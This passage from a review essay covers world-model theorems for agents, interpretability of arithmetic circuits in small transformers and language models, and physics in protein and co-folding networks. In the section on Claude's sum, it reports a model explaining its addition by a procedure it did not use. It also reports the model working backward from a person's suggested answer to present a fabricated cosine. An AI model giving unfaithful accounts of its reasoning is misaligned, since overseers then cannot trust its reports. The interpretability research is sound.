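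An observer can estimate the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 30% of pushes. Its goal is to push the door ten times and end with either at most $r$ openings or more than $r$, and its first action commits it to one of these results. A competent robot chooses the likelier one. The probability of at most 2 openings is 0.38 and that of at most 3 is 0.65, so the robot switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ goes from 2 to 3. An observer who didn't know how often the door opens could infer from this switch that its probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, the range would be 0.296 to 0.306.

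By giving the agent goals like these for every state, action and next state, the observer obtains an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.3, the failure rate is 10% and the depth is 1,001, the error is at most about 0.02. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. An error of 0.02 is harmless when estimating how often a door opens if the true rate is 30%, but an estimate with that error could miss a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion.

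The proof assumes a deterministic agent in a finite environment with unchanging laws, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Reliable performance on average may therefore be enough in practice, at least in a small environment.

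Handling many goals requires less knowledge than handling many interventions. To plan in the factory, an agent needs to know how likely each combination of valve and alarm is after each of its actions. If the valve and the alarm change within the same time step, the agent usually can't tell from these probabilities which causes the other. It can therefore be optimal for every goal without knowing the causal direction, but it would fail if someone tampered with the valve.

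All of this is consistent with value equivalence. Each new goal in the theorem changes how much the outcomes are worth, as a new prize does in the gamble, and so reveals models that were right only about the old values. MuZero trains for one kind of success in each game, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its model to be accurate about everything else.

### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random, and it may see only noisy or incomplete observations of the state.

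If an agent can choose at random, its failure rate must be below one half for an observer to learn about the door from its choices. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most $r$ openings" and "more than $r$" succeeds half the time. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-tossing agent's failure rate is at most one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. An agent with a failure rate below one half must choose the likelier option more often when the difference in likelihood is large enough. The observer can then find the switching point, but with a larger error than for a deterministic agent.

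Cifuentes also shows that, for a deterministic agent, much simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer the robot a choice between one opening on a single push and several failures in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, the robot prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (24%). From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With such goals, the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

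The result for hidden states is odder because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times without knowing it. Its only real decision is the first one, when it commits to the more likely option, and for that it must know the probability.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. The result depends on goals that refer to true states the agent can't see. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent that always sees the same thing can succeed without knowing anything about the environment. The result is therefore less relevant to a network that learns only from what it observes, because its training goals can only refer to observations. Penalising delay might also make the theorem false.

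### Information in the policy and features in the network

All three theorems concern an agent's policy, meaning what it would do for every goal or under every intervention. They show that someone who knew the whole policy could work out the environment's probabilities, but not that the network contains a feature representing any of them.

When the robot has to choose between "at most 3 openings" and "more than 3", its activations only need to represent the answer "at most 3". An observer has to compare the robot's answers to many different goals to get the figure of 30%. A network could compute the figure every time and then compare it with $r$, in which case a probe might find it. It could also have learned a separate rule for each kind of goal, as Othello-GPT seems to have done for different parts of the board. The knowledge would then be spread over many rules in the weights, and no activation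 would vary with the probability.

*General agents contain world models* says that its theorem doesn't show how the agent uses its knowledge, for instance whether it plans. But the paper also states that any such agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but it doesn't follow that the activations for a single goal, which are what a researcher probes, encode the model.

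The paper also argues that editing activations to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because the test amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions and therefore has a causal model. This objection seems weak when applied to experiments such as the edits to Othello-GPT's board. The researchers there measured whether the predicted moves matched the edited board instead of assuming they would, and they could have found that the moves did not match.

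The theorems can also miss an agent's accurate model if the agent plans badly with it. The agent's choices would then reveal little about the environment, but a probe might still find the model.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Cognitive scientists have a similar dispute about animal perception. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful action, whether or not they resemble the world, just as icons on a computer screen are useful without resembling the circuits. They support this with evolutionary simulations and a theorem published in 2021 called "fitness beats truth".

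*Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (Worden, 2024) describes the game behind the theorem. Two animals look at the same territories and receive the same partial information about how much food each contains. An animal has to eat everything in the territory it chooses, so too much food can be as bad as too little. The "truth" animal works out the most likely amount in each territory and prefers the one closest to what it needs. The "fitness" animal works out each territory's average payoff across all possible amounts and prefers the highest. Over many generations, the fitness animals drive the truth animals to extinction.

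For example, suppose that 5 units of food are worth 10 points to an animal, 4 units are worth 8 points, and 0 or 10 units are worth nothing. One territory has a 40% chance of holding 5 units, a 30% chance of holding none and a 30% chance of holding 10. Another is certain to hold 4 units. The truth animal goes to the first territory because its most likely amount is ideal, and gets 4 points on average. The fitness animal goes to the second and gets 8 points.

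The fitness animal wins because it makes fuller use of the same probabilities its rival has, not because its information is false. The truth animal discards everything except its best guess. The example still supports a weaker version of Hoffman's view. Once an animal has worked out that the territories are worth 4 and 8, it can forget how much food they contain, just as a network that reports the sum of two dice can discard the individual faces.

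Worden objects that each animal in the game makes only one simple choice, whereas moving a limb, catching prey or landing on a branch takes a long series of precise adjustments that all depend on the same facts about where things are. He argues that shortcuts may be enough to decide whether to eat something, but that for controlling movement "fitness needs truth". His argument is persuasive for the layout of nearby space, but it gives no reason to expect accurate perception of properties that affect only one decision, such as whether a fruit is ripe.

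*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an agent with a single decision to make, whether to report the left digit as 0 or 1. An agent that only distinguishes {00, 01} from {10, 11} keeps one bit of information and is always right. An agent that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states keeps 1.5 bits on average and is right only 75% of the time. An agent with less information can therefore get a higher payoff, but only if it keeps the information its decision needs. Splitting a group of states into smaller groups never lowers the best possible payoff, as long as there is no penalty for keeping the extra information.

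When there is a penalty for each bit an agent uses, the best choice depends on the number of tasks. Suppose each correct answer scores 1 and each bit subtracts 0.1. If only the left digit matters, the one-bit agent scores 0.9, and an agent that uses two bits to distinguish all four states scores 0.8. If the task is to report the left digit half the time and the right digit the other half, the one-bit agent can only guess when asked for the right digit, so its average score falls to 0.65, while the two-bit agent still scores 0.8.

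Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) make this argument about real perception in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. A person may look at a stick to judge whether it would burn well, and later to judge whether it would make a good weapon. The stick looks the same each time, so one way of seeing it has to serve both goals. In their evolutionary simulations, perception had to become more accurate as the need for flexible goals increased.

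The argument depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. An animal that could see the stick differently for each purpose would need to perceive only the functional property relevant to its current purpose. The same condition should apply to networks. If a network receives its goal together with its observations, it could compute different features for different goals and still satisfy the theorems about general agents. If the early layers process the observations without access to the goal, their features have to serve every goal, so they are a better place to look for an accurate representation of the hidden state.

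## Arithmetic: right answers by a different procedure

The theorems about agents concern what a competent policy must contain, not how a network computes its choices. Addition lets researchers study the computation separately, because the right answer is always known and many procedures produce it.

Most of the sums in a language model's training text came from people or calculators. A person adding 36 and 59 adds the ones to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds the tens to get 9. A calculator does much the same in binary. The answer, 95, doesn't show which procedure produced it, so all procedures that reliably give the right answer are predictively equivalent. The text does contain some clues about how people add. They sometimes forget to carry, which makes a sum ten too small, and some pages show the working as well as the answer. A network could use these clues to learn the human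 procedure, but it doesn't need them to get sums right.

### Addition on a dial

Researchers first worked out a network's whole procedure by studying small models that add modulo a number. Adding modulo 12 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 12, as on a clock face, where 8 hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with an arbitrary symbol for each number. The network first memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

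The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

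For 7 and 8, these give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so the angle is 90°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 90°. The answer 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87, so the margin is narrow.

A second dial widens the right answer's lead. Suppose each number on this dial is five hours further round than the one before, instead of one hour. Then 7 is at 11 o'clock and 8 is at 4 o'clock, and adding their angles still gives 3 o'clock. The number 3 is also at 3 o'clock, but its neighbours 2 and 4 are at 10 o'clock and 8 o'clock, so each scores −0.87. When the scores from both dials are added, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no other number scores more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five dials. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything at other frequencies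 slightly improved it.

The network uses rotations, while the program that produced its data computes remainders without them, so the network did not copy the program's procedure. It still learned the general rule, because rotations combine in the same way as numbers add modulo 113 for every pair, including the 70% of pairs that were not in its training data. Nobody has found a general rule of this kind in the Othello networks.

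### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the clock and found that some networks use another one. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the network with fixed attention weights took the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies just inside the rim at 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also make 3, lies at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre. One line through the centre passes through both, and through the midpoint of every other pair that makes 3. The network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on. The lines divide the dial into slices, which gives the pizza procedure its name. The clock procedure requires the network to multiply its two inputs, but the pizza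 procedure needs only something like an absolute value, which is easy for an ordinary layer to compute.

The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but nearly opposite ones cause the same problem. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

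This weakness helped Zhong and colleagues tell the procedures apart. The score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are under the pizza procedure, but not under the clock. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A probe for the input numbers would have found circles in both networks and missed the difference, so even knowing exactly what a network's features represent may not be enough to identify its procedure.

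*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both procedures as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. For a 12-hour dial, the theorem implies that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify it. The number 59 is prime, so it can't be factored this way, but a group of neurons can still respond to roughly every fourth number, and several groups with different spacings can together single out one answer. So whether two networks add in the same way depends on how much detail the description includes.

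Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the use of a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The features therefore accurately describe the exponents rather than the numbers themselves.

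### Helices and heuristics in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that a straight line and four circles describe the activations for a number $a$ well:

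$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top} \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine quantities into the network's activation space. A line and a circle together make a helix. The circle with period 10 puts 36 in the same place as 6 and 16, so it gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 shows whether the number is even, and the line and the longest circle give its approximate size.

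To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and then replaced its activations with the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.2 points, nearly as much as restoring the original activations in full (8.3). In later layers, they found a helix for the sum, and they conclude that the models use the clock procedure. The evidence for this procedure is weaker than the evidence for the helix, because they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B. They also chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

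In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They looked at individual neurons and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular remainder or to the size of one input. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, but most of these neurons raise the score of the right one.

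In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted one of the types that Nikankin and colleagues had defined. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other sums. The researchers defined the types by their own inspection, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern to count as matching it, so the labels are approximate.

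The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, but it also responds to one position on the circle with period 10. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show how such neurons can together carry out a systematic procedure that none of them performs alone. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons that fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron contributes a small arrow in the plane of its group's circle, and the group's arrows add up to one that points at the right remainder. Switching off these 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

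Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. When they transferred the part of the activations that carried the result from a question about months to an ordinary sum, the model tended to output the number, such as 14, and never a month. The model also represents the months on a circle, which can be decoded from its activations. Unlike the clock networks, however, it apparently doesn't add by rotating around that circle.

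Philosophers have begun to interpret such results. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, regard a compact circuit that replaces memorised facts as a grasp of the underlying principle, but add that models, unlike people, run many different mechanisms in parallel. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that neural networks often have a "fractured" understanding, which tracks real regularities through locally reliable fragments that don't match the subject's natural variables. Language models certainly contain such fragments, but it isn't obvious that digits are the natural variables of arithmetic. The number 36 consists of three tens and six ones, but it is equally true that it is even and one more than a multiple of 5, so features based on these properties describe numbers accurately even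 though they don't match the way people add.

### Claude's sum and its explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable substitute and followed which features influenced which. They found two parallel paths. In one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

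This procedure works without carrying. A person carries because the tens column alone gives 8 and the ones add another ten. The rough estimate already includes the ones, so it is enough to determine the tens digit. The path for the last digit is closer to what people do, because it is effectively a memorised table of one-digit sums.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also responds in texts that contain no written sum. For example, it responds just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The year in the citation came from a publisher issuing one volume a year, not from someone adding two numbers. The network uses the same feature for the citation and for written sums because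 the last digits follow the same rule, even though the mechanisms behind them have nothing else in common.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, which represented the sum's rough size and its last digit. They attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation to how it acquired the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the adding circuit developed because it produced right answers.

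The explanation therefore correctly describes how the people who wrote the training text add, which is the mechanism that generated the data, but not how the network added. So the network contains information about carrying, and can put it into words, without using it to compute the sum.

Written working sometimes matches the model's internal computation. When the same model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its features showed it taking the square root of 64, as the text did. But when it was asked for 5 times a cosine it couldn't compute, and a person had suggested that the result was 4, it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The researchers warn that their method misses some of a network's computation, and the account of addition rests on a few traced examples.

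### Errors that reveal the procedure

Wrong answers are more informative than right ones, which look the same whatever the procedure. A procedure like Claude's should produce answers that are off by ten whenever the rough estimate is off by more than five. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95. Forgetting to carry also gives 85, so telling the two procedures apart requires looking at which sums go wrong.

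Kantamneni and Tegmark made this comparison for GPT-J, which got about a fifth of the sums wrong. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were ten too small and 28% were ten too large. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that were ten too small, because these were not significantly more common in sums that require a carry. The errors seem to come from the last step, where GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right one also score highly.

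The errors with months fit the procedure that Feucht and colleagues found. For intervals of up to a year, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time, and most of its mistakes came when the answer fell in the following year. If the model rotated around a circle of months, going from December to January should be no harder than going from June to July. Adding first and converting afterwards requires an extra step when the answer crosses into the next year. Even when the model gave the wrong month, the transferred activations produced the correct sum in 63% of tests.

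These language models all represent each number as a single symbol and output the whole answer at once. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which handle one digit at a time might work differently. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The carry is a functional property here because the model writes the answer from left to right and, whatever procedure it uses, has to account for carries from columns it hasn't reached.

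Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so for the hundreds column $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in the estimate wouldn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it could change it from 1 to 2.

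The model's mistakes follow this pattern. Most were off by one. Mistakes were frequent when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 reproduced the error rates fairly well, with an R² of 0.80. Probes also suggested that the carry was the weak part. Digits computed from a decoded column sum and a decoded carry were right 86.7% of the time. Supplying the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%.

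An intervention in the same study is less convincing. Wen and colleagues pushed the final layer's activations from the average for a carry of 1 towards the average for a carry of 2, and the output changed from 4 to 5. But the two averages also differed in the output digit, so a direction that represented only that digit would have had the same effect. Editing the carry in an earlier layer, before the model has computed the output digit, would be a better test.

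Sums are hardest for an estimate of this kind when a carry passes through many columns. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that a one-layer transformer trained on five-digit addition failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222. For the first digit of the answer, $\Phi$ is exactly 1 for this sum and 0.99999 for 77,777 + 22,222. Fewer than one in 20,000 random five-digit sums contain a carry chain this long, so getting them wrong barely raises the loss when a network is trained on random sums. Someone who carries from right to left would find the sum no harder than any other, because each column needs only the 1 carried from the column to its right.

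## Proteins and weather: scientific models and the physics behind their data

A network can add correctly without following the procedure people use, so correct answers alone don't show which procedure it follows. This uncertainty matters more for networks that predict protein shapes or next week's weather, because scientists want to rely on them in new conditions. The physics in both fields is well established but much harder to compute than the orbit of a single planet.

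### Contacts without forces

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Several forces shape the fold. For example, opposite charges attract, and oily (hydrophobic) residues, as amino acids in a chain are called, cluster away from water. A protein language model such as ESM2 reads only sequences, written in a 20-letter alphabet with one letter for each amino acid, and is not given the shapes or forces. In training, the network learns to predict hidden letters from the rest of the sequence.

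The sequences contain traces of the shape. As Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, explain, if two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can create selective pressure for the other to mutate. Suppose positions 20 and 85 touch, and the protein is stable only if one of them is lysine (K), which is positively charged, and the other is glutamate (E), which is negatively charged. A thousand related sequences might then look like this:

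| | K at position 85 | E at position 85 |
|---|---|---|
| K at position 20 | 50 | 450 |
| E at position 20 | 450 | 50 |

Position 85 is K in half of the sequences, so a network that ignores position 20 can only guess. A network that uses position 20 is right 90% of the time, and its average loss is 0.47 bits instead of 1 bit. Training therefore leads the network to learn which positions depend on each other, and strongly dependent positions usually touch.

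This calculation does not use charge. The counts, the loss and the predicted contact would all stay the same if arbitrary symbols replaced K and E. Two residues that never touch may also vary together because both touch a third, or because the sequences descend from a few common ancestors.

The mechanism behind a protein language model's data is evolution, together with biologists' choices about which species to sequence. The physics of folding affects the data only by influencing which proteins survive. The review *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the probabilities these models give to a sequence partly reflect how often biologists have sampled its relatives. That sampling is part of the mechanism behind the data, but it isn't what a biologist wants to know about a protein.

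### What the denial of physics rests on

Sparse autoencoders have found features in protein language models that match known biology. Some respond to active sites, where a protein does its chemical work. Others respond to zinc fingers, which are small folds held in shape by a zinc ion, or to disulfide bonds, which link two cysteine residues. Disulfide bonds are a real part of the folded protein, but a feature that responded to pairs of cysteines that evolution conserves together would get the same label without representing the bond's chemistry.

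Cai and colleagues conclude that these models capture functional properties, such as which mutations a protein tolerates, and there is good evidence for this. The models' probabilities correlate with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins, though only moderately across a benchmark of more than 200 experiments. Some proteins designed by such models also work in the laboratory.

The review also denies that the models capture physical mechanisms. It says a model that predicts contacts has "no representation of the physical and chemical forces that drive folding", but cites no study for this. The closest evidence elsewhere in the review is of wrong predictions. For instance, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, largely fails to predict how a destabilising mutation disrupts a protein's structure. Such failures show that a network doesn't use the physics well, but it could still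 represent it.

The denial is also hard to reconcile with other statements in the review. Cai and colleagues write that knowledge may be present in a network but hard to extract, and that for most models nobody knows whether a correct prediction reflects real biology. They also report that the models group amino acids by charge and hydrophobicity, two properties behind these forces. A more defensible claim would be that training on sequences doesn't require a network to represent the forces, and that nobody has shown that a network does represent them.

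### An energy function in AlphaFold?

The review extends its point to networks that predict structure from sequence, but Roney and Ovchinnikov had argued in 2022 that AlphaFold learned an approximate energy function. A protein tends to settle into a shape with low free energy. In principle, one could find that shape by calculating the energy of every possible shape, but there are far too many to check them all. Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold normally receives an alignment, a set of related sequences that reveals which positions mutate together. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold needs the alignment mainly to find roughly the right shape, and can judge and refine a shape without it.

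To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold the sequence and a candidate structure, called a decoy. They hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains (the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another). They scored each decoy by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence measures by the similarity between its output and the decoy. For 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, the average rank correlation between this score and the decoy's true quality was 0.925. Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand, reached 0.760, and the best earlier machine-learning method reached 0.831. Without a decoy or an alignment, AlphaFold predicted the same proteins poorly, with an average similarity to the true structure of 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

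AlphaFold can judge a shape it couldn't have found, and that ability can't come from co-mutation in an alignment. However, Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that has its best values near the true structure and generally correlates with how likely the protein is to adopt a shape. They don't mean a literal thermodynamic energy. A function that measured how well a sequence and a shape resemble known pairs would qualify. AlphaFold is also trained to estimate its own accuracy, so the quality of a structure is a functional property for it. Rosetta scored lower, so a model that judges structures better doesn't necessarily represent more physics.

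A literal energy function would also predict how much a mutation destabilises a protein, and AlphaFold 2 largely fails to do this. The argument therefore supports the claim that AlphaFold 2 has learned accurately which shapes suit which sequences, but not that it represents the forces. The argument also rests entirely on AlphaFold's outputs.

### Charges that pull strands together

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, examined activations inside the structure predictors ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. To find a direction for charge, they subtracted the average activation for negatively charged residues from the average for positively charged ones. They then chose proteins in which a short loop joins two helices and, without changing the sequence, pushed one helix's activations towards positive charge and the other's towards negative.

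In all three networks, this often turned the helices into a hairpin, two strands lying side by side. When Lu and colleagues gave both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms (Å), or one nanometre, apart. The distance changed smoothly with the strength of the edit, and random directions had weaker effects. Reversing a direction for hydrophobicity on the two sides of a helix increased the share of the oily side exposed to water by 24 to 43 percentage points, depending on the network.

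Being able to decode a residue's charge proves little, because the charge follows directly from the amino acid's letter. The edits are better evidence, because they show that the networks use charge and that its effect has the right sign. This complicates the view that such networks contain none of the physics. But pushing activations towards positive charge also makes a residue look more like lysine or arginine, and the training structures contain many hairpins in which lysine faces glutamate. A network that had learned only which residues tend to face each other would respond in much the same way. Nobody has shown that the effect of charge varies with distance as an electrical force does.

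The effect of charge was concentrated in the early layers, while later layers approximately represent the distances between residues. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports a similar division in ESMFold, where 91% of the sparse-autoencoder features for pairs of residues were geometric. It also traces how features influence one another, and known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links. A language model named the features, so the 73% figure depends partly on how accurate the names are.

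### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer networks also predict where a ligand, such as a drug molecule, sits on a protein. This is called co-folding because the network predicts both structures together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 by destroying the site where a ligand binds.

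Masters and colleagues' main case was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged residues in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The team replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. They first used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the main attractions. Then they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the site. Finally, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity, for example alanine with tryptophan.

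They also simulated the physics of each altered complex to estimate how likely the ligand was to stay bound:

| Change | Bound in simulation | Where the networks put the ligand |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% | all four in the site |
| Residues replaced with glycine | 42% | all four in the site |
| Residues replaced with phenylalanine | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold in the site, the others shifted but still close |
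| Residues replaced with dissimilar ones | 0% | all four in the site |
| ATP's tail replaced with a positive group | 0% | all four in nearly the same position |

Some of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The results were similar for MEK1, a protein complex that none of the networks had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 placed its ligand almost correctly before the changes and hardly moved it afterwards. RoseTTAFold never placed it correctly.

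Masters and colleagues then applied the three kinds of replacement to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Of the ligands AlphaFold 3 had originally placed within 2 Å of the true position, more than half stayed there after each kind of replacement. Among high-confidence predictions, 42% to 52% were still within 2 Å of the original position, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins.

The glycine results are much weaker evidence than the phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue results. In the simulation, ATP remained bound to the stripped site 42% of the time, so a prediction that left it there was not clearly wrong.

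The networks did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually moved it out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. They treat this as the expected response, but in their own simulation, glucose with one added methyl group was still bound 81% of the time. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 also partly displaced the altered ATP once it carried three positive charges.

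One explanation from Masters and colleagues is that the networks also use related sequences and known structures. Replacing a few residues probably doesn't change which of these a database search finds, so most of the input stays the same. The training data may also explain the result, because almost every protein with CDK2's overall sequence also has CDK2's binding site. Recognising the protein therefore leads to nearly the same predictions as calculating the attractions. The known structures also show molecules that did bind, and a co-folding network has to put the ligand somewhere, so the loss does little to train it to recognise when a ligand would not bind.

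Both studies include Boltz-1. Its charge feature affects how parts of a protein come together, yet the network leaves a positively charged ligand in a positively charged pocket. If the feature represented electrical attraction in general, we would expect the ligand to move.

### New ligands in familiar pockets

Altered binding sites are an artificial test, and drug designers more often want to know whether a network can place a new molecule. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four networks on 2,600 complexes made public after the networks' training cutoff. Accuracy fell steadily as the complexes became less similar to the training data. The networks usually found the right pocket but placed the molecule incorrectly within it. They did better with molecules, such as nucleotide analogues, that are bound to many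 different proteins in the training data.

Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1 but was no better on unfamiliar complexes. A version of Boltz-1 with added physical constraints produced far fewer impossible structures, but its accuracy on unfamiliar complexes fell in the same way. A prediction can therefore satisfy basic physical rules and still be wrong about where the molecule binds.

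The results look better in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026). The team had determined but not published the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein, so no network could have trained on them. For the 489 structures clear enough to judge, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that scores positions with physics-inspired formulas, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate for ligands unlike those in its training data as for similar ones.

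These findings seem to conflict because the two studies measure similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared the pockets and the ligands' positions in them. A new molecule that sits in a known pocket in the usual way is unfamiliar only by the first measure. Mac1's pocket was known, and up to 326 of the team's earlier ligands were in public databases before the networks' training cutoff. The networks appear to have learned how various chemical groups sit in such a pocket, which is more than memorising molecules but doesn't require calculating forces.

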